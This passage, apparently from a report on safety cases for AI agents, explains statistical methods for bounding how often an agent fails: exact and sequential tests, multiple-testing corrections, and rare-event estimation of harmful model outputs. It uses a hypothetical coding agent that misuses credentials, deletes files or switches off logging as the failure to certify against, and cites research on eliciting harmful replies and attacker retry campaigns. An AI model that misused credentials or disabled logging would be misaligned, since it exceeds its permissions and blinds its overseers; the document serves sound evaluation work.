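A safety case may need an upper limit on the failure probability as well as a verdict. The standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. After k violations in n runs, its one-sided upper limit is the value p_U for which

F(k; n, p_U) = α.

If the true failure probability were higher than p_U, the probability of k or fewer violations in n runs would be below α. With no violations, the equation simplifies to p_U = 1 − α^(1/n), which is 0.997% for 299 runs. With violations, p_U is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can calculate. Two violations in 628 runs give a limit just under 1%, as expected, since an agent passes a plan in the table exactly when its upper limit is at most θ.

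Most software reports a two-sided interval, which divides the 5% between the two ends. After 299 clean runs, the two-sided 95% interval extends to 1.23%, and bringing the upper end below 1% takes 368 clean runs. Both conventions are valid, but the company should choose one before it sees the results.

Other intervals are either too wide or too narrow. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checking tools they knew of. For a probability estimated from a fixed number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method, but three of those five used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with this bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. The gap is far wider for rare failures, because the Okamoto bound does not tighten when the probability is close to zero. If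 no failures are observed, establishing a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1% on an agent's failure probability takes 14,979 runs with the Okamoto bound and 299 with Clopper–Pearson.

Intervals that are too narrow are more dangerous. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. If no run fails, both the rate and the estimated error are zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0, even after only ten runs. The Wilson interval, which is also popular, avoids this problem, but Budde and colleagues also class it as unsound. Its one-sided 95% upper limit drops below 1% after 268 runs without a failure. An agent that fails in 1% of sessions has a 6.8% chance of completing 268 runs without a failure, so the true confidence level is about 93%. Bhardwaj's tool uses the two-sided Wilson interval by default, which leaves some margin for this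 error.

### Looking at the results early

All these plans assume that the company fixes n beforehand and checks the result once. When runs are expensive, the company will be strongly tempted to extend a failed test. Suppose it plans 299 runs and finds one violation. Since 473 runs with one violation would also be enough, it continues to 473. If it finds a second violation, it extends the test to 628. Each of the three plans limits false clearance to 5% when chosen in advance, but if the company uses them one after another, an agent that fails in exactly 1% of sessions has three chances to pass and is cleared 9.3% of the time.

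The error rate grows with the number of checks. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good language models answering 2,000 questions, with a check after every ten questions and a nominal error limit of 5%. Since the models were tied, any ranking that separated them was a mistake. Standard fixed-sample methods made this mistake in 30% to 51% of the simulated evaluations, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for repeated checks. With a single planned check, the standard methods erred less than 4% of the time, so the repeated checks caused the errors above the 5% limit.

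Budde and colleagues found the same problem in the stopping rules of statistical model checkers. Many tools recompute a confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, but the width of the interval depends on the results. When failures are rare, the interval is narrowest after a stretch without any, so the tool tends to stop when the record makes the system look better than it is. The problem remains even if the tool computes a valid Clopper–Pearson interval after every run. Only two of the ten tools that choose their own number of runs did so soundly, and both used the Okamoto bound.

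To measure the effect, Budde and colleagues ran 44 benchmark problems about average quantities, such as expected costs, whose true values they knew or could compute closely. Stopping when a nominal 95% interval became narrow enough gave too many wrong results on 16 of them. On the worst one, the interval contained the true value only 72% of the time. The average over all problems was 93.7%, so a developer who tried the tool on a few examples might not notice anything wrong.

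A company can avoid the problem by fixing n in advance. It can also work in two steps, spending part of α on a rough first estimate and using that estimate to set the number of runs in the main test. Or it can use a test that accounts for checking the results after every run.

### Wald's sequential test

The best-known test of this kind comes from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The sequential probability ratio test compares two particular agents, a bad one that fails at rate θ and a good one that fails at rate p₁. After m runs with d violations, the tester calculates how many times more probable this record is for the bad agent than for the good one:

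L = (θ/p₁)ᵈ × ((1 − θ)/(1 − p₁))ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

With θ = 1%, p₁ = 0.1% and α = β = 5%, the test goes as follows.

1. Start with L = 1.
2. After a violation, multiply L by 0.01/0.001 = 10. After a clean run, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
3. Clear the agent if L has fallen to α/(1 − β) = 1/19 or less. Refuse it if L has risen to (1 − α)/β = 19 or more. Otherwise do another run.

Every record that ends in clearance has L at or below the lower boundary of 1/19, so it is at most 1/19 as probable for the bad agent as for the good one. The same bound holds when the probabilities of these records are added up, so the test clears the bad agent at most 1/19 as often as the good one. If it clears the good agent 95% of the time, it clears the bad one at most 5% of the time. The same reasoning about records that end in refusal gives the upper boundary.

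The argument also shows the correct direction of the rule, which some of the literature reverses. Legay and Delahaye define p as the probability of satisfying the property and put the hypothesis that p is too low in the numerator of their ratio. A large ratio is therefore evidence that the system is bad, but their rule accepts the system when the ratio is large. Younes and Simmons printed the same reversed rule in 2002. The correct version appears in a tutorial by Legay and Viswanathan (2009), *Simulation + Hypothesis Testing for Solving the Probabilistic Model Checking Problem*, and in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026). A program that followed the reversed rule would reject an agent after a long clean record and accept one that kept failing. Anyone who writes or buys a program for this test can check for the error by giving it only clean runs.

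In the example, an agent without violations passes after 326 runs. One violation cancels the effect of about 254 clean runs, so an agent with one early violation needs 581 runs in all. The test ends in refusal if a second violation comes before the 184th clean run, which happens about 55% of the time for an agent with a 1% violation rate per run.

For an agent at p₁, Wald's formula for the average number of runs gives about 393. The formula assumes that L stops exactly on a boundary, but a violation multiplies L by ten and usually takes it well past the upper boundary. Calculating the average from the possible sequences of runs gives about 415. In 72% of tests, this agent passes after 326 runs, while the fixed plan takes 628, or at best 626 if no violation has occurred by then. Legay and Viswanathan note that Wald's test minimizes the average number of runs at both p₁ and θ.

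Despite the saving, the budget is somewhat uncertain because the test has no maximum length. It tends to take longest when the true failure probability lies between p₁ and θ. The company can set a maximum and refuse any agent that has not cleared by then, which increases false refusals but cannot increase false clearances.

Wald's boundaries are also only approximate. In this example the actual chance of false refusal is about 2.3%, well within the limit, but the chance of false clearance is about 5.1%, slightly above it. Because the test refuses fewer good agents than planned, it clears more than 95% of them, and the chance of false clearance is about 1/19 of that share, which is more than 5%. Younes and Simmons mention the approximation in a footnote, and a formula in Legay and Viswanathan's tutorial limits the chance of false clearance to 5.3% here. A company that has promised 95% confidence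 can remove the excess by clearing the agent at L ≤ α, or 1/20, instead of 1/19, which raises the number of clean runs needed from 326 to 332.

This stricter boundary stays valid however often the company checks the results, as a gambling analogy shows. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on clean runs. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%, and each violation divides it by ten. If the agent fails in exactly 1% of runs, the game is fair, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the agent is worse, the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most 1 in 20, whenever the gambler chooses to stop. The gambler's money is 1/L, so clearing the agent only at twenty dollars keeps the probability of false clearance at or below 5%.

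Statisticians call a running score of this kind an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language model evaluations in which each answer receives a numerical loss, so an evaluator can keep updating an interval and stop at any time. The company could do the same with its 299-run plan. If it expects to check the results early, it should plan on 332 clean runs from the start, 11% more.

In Legay and Viswanathan's figures for the sequential test, narrowing the indifference region from 0.1 to 0.005 with both error limits at 2% raised the number of runs from 55 to 1,056. With the region fixed at 0.02, tightening both error limits from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰ raised it only from 335 to 1,467. A developer can thus get a higher confidence level with fairly few extra runs, but a lower tolerated rate, or a p₁ closer to θ, requires many more.

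### What the runs cost

For the small simulations that statistical model checkers usually handle, a few thousand runs take seconds or minutes. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, each run took roughly seven and a half minutes because it needed 61 calls to a language model, at about 7.3 seconds each. Twenty runs were enough only because the target was an interval of width 0.1 around an average, which is far too wide for checking a rate against a tolerated limit of 1%. The analysis used the tool MultiVeStA. According to a survey by Budde and colleagues, the tool's default stopping rule is the one that did badly on their benchmarks, so the stated 95% confidence level is approximate.

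At the same pace, one machine would take the following times to complete the plans in this section. The sequential figures are averages for an agent that fails a tenth as often as θ allows.

| Plan | Runs for θ = 1% | Time | Runs for θ = 0.1% | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violations allowed | 299 | 37 hours | 2,995 | 15 days |
| Sequential | about 415 | 51 hours | about 4,200 | 22 days |
| Up to two violations | 628 | 78 hours | 6,294 | 32 days |

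The coding agent's sessions can be longer. A session of 200 steps, with one 7.3-second call per step, takes 24 minutes, so 6,294 sessions take 106 days on one machine or about a day on a hundred. A company that runs a sequential test on many machines should enter the results in the order the sessions started, to avoid the bias towards fast sessions.

Bhardwaj assumes that a complete agent run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so the 6,294 sessions would cost roughly $31,000 to $94,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments used simpler tasks and cost $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. Sequential testing cut the number of trials in those experiments by 78%, but the size of the saving depends on the fixed plan that sequential testing replaces. In the example above, the saving is about a third. Compared with the 299-run rule, the sequential test saves no runs, though it rejects far fewer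 good agents.

Cost is one possible reason evaluators stop too soon. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) points out that evaluations readily show that a model can do something dangerous but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't. The paper uses a one-sided test of the kind described here to test for absence. The evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that the model has the capability, defined as succeeding in at least a threshold share of attempts. The paper derives exact tests and a version of Wald's test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

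Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then applied these methods to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a dangerous capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the evaluators had made too few attempts to have a good chance of establishing the claim even if it was true. For example, fifty attempts without a success put a 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the success rate, so no result from fifty attempts could support a policy claim that implies a rate below 1%. The models may well lack these capabilities, but the evaluations are weak evidence for that.

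### Several properties at once

The company will probably have several properties to test, such as not using stray credentials, not deleting files outside the project and not switching off logging. It can check all of them on the same session logs, so testing ten properties need not take ten times as many sessions as testing one. It may have to adjust the error limits, depending on what it intends to claim.

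The company doesn't need to adjust α if it makes a single claim, that the agent is acceptable on all ten properties, and clears the agent only if it passes all ten tests. This holds even when the ten results are strongly correlated, as they may well be if they come from the same sessions.

The limit on false refusal does need adjusting. Under the 628-run plan, each test has a 2.6% chance of refusing an agent at p₁, so ten tests could have up to a 26% chance of refusing it. To prevent this, Legay and Viswanathan divide β among the tests. If the total β is 5%, each of the ten tests may refuse a good agent at most 0.5% of the time. Meeting this limit takes at least 913 runs, with four violations of each property allowed.

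Younes and Simmons also divided α, the limit on false clearance, among the properties. This division was unnecessary and resulted from their reversed reading of the error limits. For ten properties, it would raise the number of clean runs required by the zero-failure rule from 299 to 528.

Suppose instead that the company publishes a separate statement for each of the ten properties and expects readers to rely on whichever statements it can support. If all ten properties are in fact unacceptable and each test has a 5% chance of false clearance, the chance of at least one false statement is 40% when the results are independent and can reach 50% when they are not. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the company can apply the Bonferroni correction and test each property at α/10, which justifies the 528 clean runs.

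Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It uses each property's p-value, which is the probability that an agent failing at exactly the tolerated rate would have produced no more violations than the tester saw. The company sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with α/10, the next with α/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It can make its claims for the properties before that point. Bhardwaj's tool applies Holm's method across test scenarios, but its starting hypothesis is that the agent meets the target, so the correction limits false alarms and not false clearances.

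For claims about several dangerous capabilities, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive the Bonferroni correction and a correction based on Simes's test, which uses sorted p-values. On its own, Simes's test can reject only the hypothesis that the model has all of the capabilities, so an evaluator needs a further procedure to say which ones are absent.

The company must also apply a correction if it tests several versions of the agent and deploys the first that passes. If ten unacceptable versions are each tested on 299 fresh sessions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The final test report may show only that version's 299 clean runs, which look the same as a sound result. If the company expects to try up to ten versions, it can require 528 clean runs of each, and it should report every version it tested.

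## Failures too rare to observe by ordinary testing

Suppose the company starts selling its coding agent, and customers run 10 million sessions a year. If the agent's failure probability were 1 in 10,000, customers would see about 1,000 misused credentials a year. To expect no more than one a year, the company has to show that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million. The table uses the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence. The times assume one machine and 24 minutes a session, and the costs assume $5 a run, the lower end of Bhardwaj's range.

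| Failure probability to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 days | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.4 years | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 1,370 years | $150 million |

A thousand machines would need about 16 months for the last row, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. The same difficulty arises with chatbots. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-trained model may produce no unsafe output under any feasible sampling budget.

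### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Software engineers met this problem decades before language models. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could demonstrate the very low failure rates that some industries were demanding of complex software. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the immediate trigger was a requirement of less than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, of failure-free operation.

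Their best-known result concerns what a clean record allows us to predict. Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about the agent beforehand and treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. An agent with failure probability p completes n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, this is 1/(n + 1). The average probability of 2n clean runs is 1/(2n + 1). So the probability of n more clean runs, given that the first n were clean, is

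(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

which is about one half for any large n. After 30,000 clean sessions, this reviewer should give even odds that the next 30,000 will also be clean. For the next 10 million, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.3%. To be 95% sure of 10 million clean sessions, the reviewer would first have to see 190 million.

The uniform prior is arguably far too pessimistic, since it gives even odds that the agent fails in more than half its sessions. A reviewer who has studied the agent can reasonably start from a more favorable prior and end up well above one half. But the improvement then depends on the evidence for that prior, which someone has to check. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the other kinds of evidence available to engineers, such as models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, calculations from component reliability, and appeals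 to good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources raises the level of reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not by enough.

### What prior evidence can add

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use prior evidence without requiring more opinions from the reviewer than the evidence supports. The reviewer states one or two beliefs instead of a complete prior. The method then gives the least favorable result across all priors consistent with those beliefs, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

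Suppose the reviewer gives probability b to the claim that p is at most some very low rate ε, and wants to know how strongly to believe that p is at most θ, which is higher than ε. The least favorable prior puts the favorable share b at exactly ε and the rest just above θ, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n clean runs, the belief that p ≤ θ is then at least

b(1 − ε)ⁿ / [b(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)ⁿ].

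The sceptical reviewer whose confidence rose from 10% to 62% after 3,000 clean sessions is an example. That calculation assumed only two kinds of agent, but anyone who initially gives at least a 10% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower would also reach at least 62% after those sessions.

Suppose a reviewer is assessing the claim that an agent fails in at most 1 session in 10 million, and is already 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million. Raising the reviewer's confidence in the claim from 90% to 95% would take 8.3 million clean sessions, meaning sessions without a failure. After 30,000 clean sessions, it would have risen only to 90.02%. For failure rates this low, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior evidence, and any feasible amount of testing adds little.

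The method does better on Littlewood and Strigini's own question. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. Consider a simple case. The company routes all of the agent's traffic through a filter that removes any credential not on the list, and a reviewer gives probability b to the filter having no gaps, so that p is exactly zero. The reviewer states no view about p if there is a gap. After n clean runs, the lowest possible probability of n more is

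2√b / (1 + √b).

This is 97% for b = 0.9, 83% for b = 0.5 and 48% for b = 0.1, so strong evidence that a failure is impossible gives a considerably better result than even odds. It helps much less with long predictions. With b = 0.9 and 30,000 clean sessions, the worst-case probability of 10 million more clean sessions is about 90%, roughly the reviewer's confidence in the filter before any testing.

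These results assume that the runs are independent, that future sessions come from the test distribution, and that the reviewer fixes b before seeing the test results. The reviewer's stated belief must also cover rates as low as the one being claimed. If a reviewer is certain that p is below 1 in a million but says nothing more, the least favorable prior puts all the probability just above 1 in 10 million, and no number of clean runs can support a rate of 1 in 10 million or lower. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* cites a study of autonomous vehicles that identified circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the required safety.

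### Importance sampling

Testers can also learn more from each run. An ordinary test records only whether a run contained a violation, but a language model also computes a probability for every token it might write next. If one particular token decides whether a run is a violation, a tester can add up the probability of that token at each step until it first appears. The average of this sum over many runs estimates the failure probability, and even runs in which the token never appears contribute to the estimate. Most violations depend on many tokens together, so testers need a more general method for them.

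Importance sampling is the standard one. The tester makes an altered version of the model that commits the violation often, and then corrects for the alteration. If f(y) is the probability that the original model produces a particular run y, and g(y) is the probability that the altered model does, the weight of that run is

w(y) = f(y) / g(y).

The tester runs the altered model N times, adds up the weights of the runs that violate the property, and divides by N. On average, this gives the original model's failure probability, provided the altered model can produce every violation that the original can. Each run's weight is a product with one factor per token. For an agent, the probabilities of the tool results cancel because the environment responds the same way to both models.

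Suppose the original agent commits a violation once in a million runs and the altered agent does so in half of its runs. If the alteration makes every violating run 500,000 times more likely, each has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 100 runs are enough to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of about 10% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

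The method can fail badly if the alteration favors some violations over others. Suppose an agent can misuse a credential in two ways. It uses a key it finds in a file with probability 10⁻⁷ and guesses a password with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. The altered agent uses found keys in half its runs but guesses passwords in only one run in a million. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly include no guessed password. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value, and all the weights will be equal, which makes the estimate look reliable. In about one test in a thousand, a guessed password appears with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate jumps to 9 × 10⁻⁴, about 900 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but almost no single test gives an estimate close to the true value.

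Long sessions make the importance weights harder to control. If the two models' probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 150 over 5,000 tokens. At 1% per token, the factor is about 4 × 10²¹.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt to apply these ideas to language models. It used very small models, with one, two and four layers, and made them deterministic so that all the randomness came from the input. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution and model. They then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵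 and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

Two of Wu and Hilton's methods were forms of importance sampling that made inputs more likely if they favored the target token. Two others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and estimated the rare probability from its tail, without searching for such inputs. Importance sampling gave the best results, and the better of the two tail methods also clearly beat ordinary sampling. However, many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton could not score, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Testers wouldn't know those probabilities in a real safety test, where an estimate of zero is especially dangerous because it implies that the failure can't happen.

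Later work studies larger models and the randomness in their outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

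To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model, which refuses less often, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They kept this version close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They compared the two methods only on requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced at least one harmful answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the method works for much smaller probabilities. The method also needs the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

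They also found that rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully with probability 5 × 10⁻¹², but the estimate for the worst of 25 paraphrases was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Even if the first estimate is accurate, a developer can learn very little from it about how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

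Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) reach much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the model to produce the event more often. A penalty limits how far the altered model drifts from the original, and the procedure strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. In most cases, the event was that a given token appeared in a short text, because the adding-up method described above provides reliable reference values for such events. For those with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when training is counted.

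The individual estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, so a true probability of 10⁻⁸ could easily be estimated as 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷. The training also needs a signal that points towards the event, which is easy to write for a single token but much harder for the misuse of a credential. Yang and colleagues warn that if this signal misses some of the ways an event can happen, the penalty can't recover them, and the observed weights may still look stable.

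### Multilevel splitting

Splitting keeps the original model and divides the path to a violation into stages. The tester needs a score that measures how close a session has come to a violation. For the coding agent, the score might rise when the agent opens a file containing a key, again when it copies the key, and again when it writes a command that would use the key.

1. Run 1,000 sessions and set the first level at the score that the best 10% reached.
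2. Discard the other 900 sessions. Copy the remaining 100 at the moment they reached the level, and continue the copies with fresh randomness until there are 1,000 sessions again.
3. Set the next level in the same way, and repeat until the level is the violation itself.
4. Multiply the shares that reached each level.

The arithmetic is similar to that of splitting a task into milestones, but here the tester restarts sessions from each level. If reaching a violation requires passing seven levels, and a tenth of the sessions pass each level, the probability of a violation is 10⁻⁷. In the ideal case, 7,000 sessions would estimate this probability with a relative standard error of about 25%. Ordinary sampling would need about 160 million sessions for the same precision.

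The ideal case requires a score that tracks how close a session is to a violation. If an agent guesses a password instead of opening a file with a key in it, the session's score stays low until the violation, and the procedure will usually discard the session at the first level. After several rounds, most of the 1,000 sessions may also descend from one or two originals and share most of their history, so they would provide much less information than 1,000 independent sessions. As with nested properties, the tester must also be able to copy the transcript and the machine at any step.

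Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried splitting on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Small changes to a text can have large effects on a model's output, so they worked with the activations in the model's last layer, which they could change gradually. They fitted a distribution to activations from ordinary inputs and used splitting to move through it towards the rare region where the model outputs the target token. The score was the margin by which the target token was ahead of or behind the strongest alternative.

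Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their better tail method never did, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens. Splitting came closer to the true values on average, although its errors varied more from token to token. The choice between splitting and the tail method depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalized the two about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, as a safety case probably should, the tail method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

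Neither result is a guarantee. The splitting method measured probabilities under the fitted distribution, which can differ from the real one where data are scarce. Some of the activations it reached may also not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. Even the reference values are imprecise for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four examples of an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

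### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

The methods so far try to reach the rare event. Extrapolation instead uses what the tester can observe and assumes that the pattern continues. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) applies it to prompts. For each prompt in a test set, the paper measures the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. Most of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the paper forecasts how high those probabilities will get.

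Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions −ln Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest values in the test set, fit a straight line after a suitable transformation, and extend it. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, 1 prompt in 10,000 will reach 0.2% and 1 in 100,000 will reach 1.7%. Thus, even if no prompt in a test set of 1,000 succeeds more than 1 time in 10,000, the results can indicate that some prompts in a larger deployment will succeed much more often.

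In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute this in a single pass. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those not within a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average.

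For a safety case, it matters more that 34% of the forecasts were too low. Jones and colleagues don't provide a 95% upper limit, which should be too low no more than 5% of the time, though they list uncertainty estimates among possible improvements. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their test sets, and they did not study what happens when deployment prompts come from a different distribution, as they would if an attacker changed tactics after each refusal.

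In smaller experiments, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of using one fixed sentence, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so they suggested importance sampling to reduce it. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the probability of harm for 7,725 paraphrased requests, then used 30% of the requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, with good accuracy. Both groups of requests came from the same pool, so the result again doesn't cover a change in what users ask.

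### Lower bounds and upper bounds

All these methods give estimates, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound on the failure probability. A lower bound is much easier to get. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute lower bounds for a single prompt with no sampling error. They treat the possible replies as a tree, with one branch for each token the model might write next. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities leading to it. A program starts at the root and repeatedly extends the most promising partial reply, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for known harmful replies. Each time the program finds a harmful reply, it adds that reply's probability to a running total, which is the lower bound.

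The total is a lower bound on the true failure probability, because it includes only harmful replies that the program has found. A poor search makes the bound weaker but still valid. The method requires that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows. The coding agent's property meets this condition because the agent cannot later undo the submission of a credential.

Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens per prompt for the search and the same number for ordinary sampling, from which they computed a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. For each prompt, the table shows the highest lower bound the search reached and the upper limit from ordinary sampling at the same settings.

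| Request | Model | Lower bound from search | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.284 |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
| Software for breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.092 |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 |

Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply to any of these requests, so its lower limits were all zero. Its upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few complete replies, from 11 in the first row to about 70 in the second. The search did not improve the upper limits. For the bomb request, the true probability could lie anywhere between 6 in 10 million and 5 in 100. The very small number for Phi-4 does not show that the model is safe, since the search may have missed the more likely harmful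 replies.

If a developer claimed that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful reply to the bomb request at most once in 10 million tries, this search would refute the claim using 1,000 tokens. Supporting the same claim by ordinary sampling would take about 30 million replies, none of them harmful.

Importance sampling has a similar asymmetry. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, however badly the altered model was chosen. If the altered model can't produce some of the violations, the average estimate is too low, but the lower bound still holds.

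An upper bound requires knowing something about every possible violation, including those that never appeared in the sample. Suppose the company could prove that every violation is at least 10,000 times more likely under the altered agent than under the original. The original's failure probability would then be at most a ten-thousandth of the altered agent's, and 2,995 clean runs of the altered agent would establish a limit of 1 in 10 million. But the proof would have to cover guessed passwords, keys hidden in images and methods that nobody at the company has thought of. No published method provides such a proof for a language model agent. Large weights in the sample can show that the condition fails, but their absence doesn't prove that it holds.

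Another way to get an upper bound, as in Gross and colleagues' trimmed calculation, is to count the unexamined part of the tree as harmful and keep exploring until that part is small enough. *Beaver*, a verification method presented at ICLR 2026, computes bounds that are valid at every stage of its search through a model's possible outputs. Like the search for lower bounds, it requires a rule that, once broken, stays broken whatever text follows. To show that the rate of harmful outputs is at most 1 in 10 million, such a method would have to account for 99.99999% of the probability. This may be feasible for short outputs in a fixed format. But for a free-form reply of 1,000 tokens, even with only half a bit of uncertainty per token, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ typical replies to examine.

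An output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. Treating the hash as random gives the probability of any particular code. Because of such cases, they remained interested in methods that reason from a model's internal workings, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments. For a large model, such reasoning depends on assumptions about independence that nobody has yet shown to hold in the extreme tail.

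The company can still use guided search on its coding agent before paying for a long test, since the test would be unnecessary if the search showed that the failure rate was at least some high value. If the search finds nothing, the upper limit on the failure rate remains 1 in 10,000 after 29,956 ordinary sessions without a failure.

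## Tasks with many steps and repeated attempts

The tests so far bound how often a single session goes wrong, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, a campaign of 1,000 tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. More generally, if each of B tries succeeds with probability at most θ, the campaign succeeds with probability at most Bθ, because the chance that at least one try succeeds never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. This is true even if the tries aren't independent, but the limit θ has to hold for every try. A test on fresh sessions measures only first tries, so its limit may not hold for the 500th, when the attacker may have learned a good deal from 499 failures.

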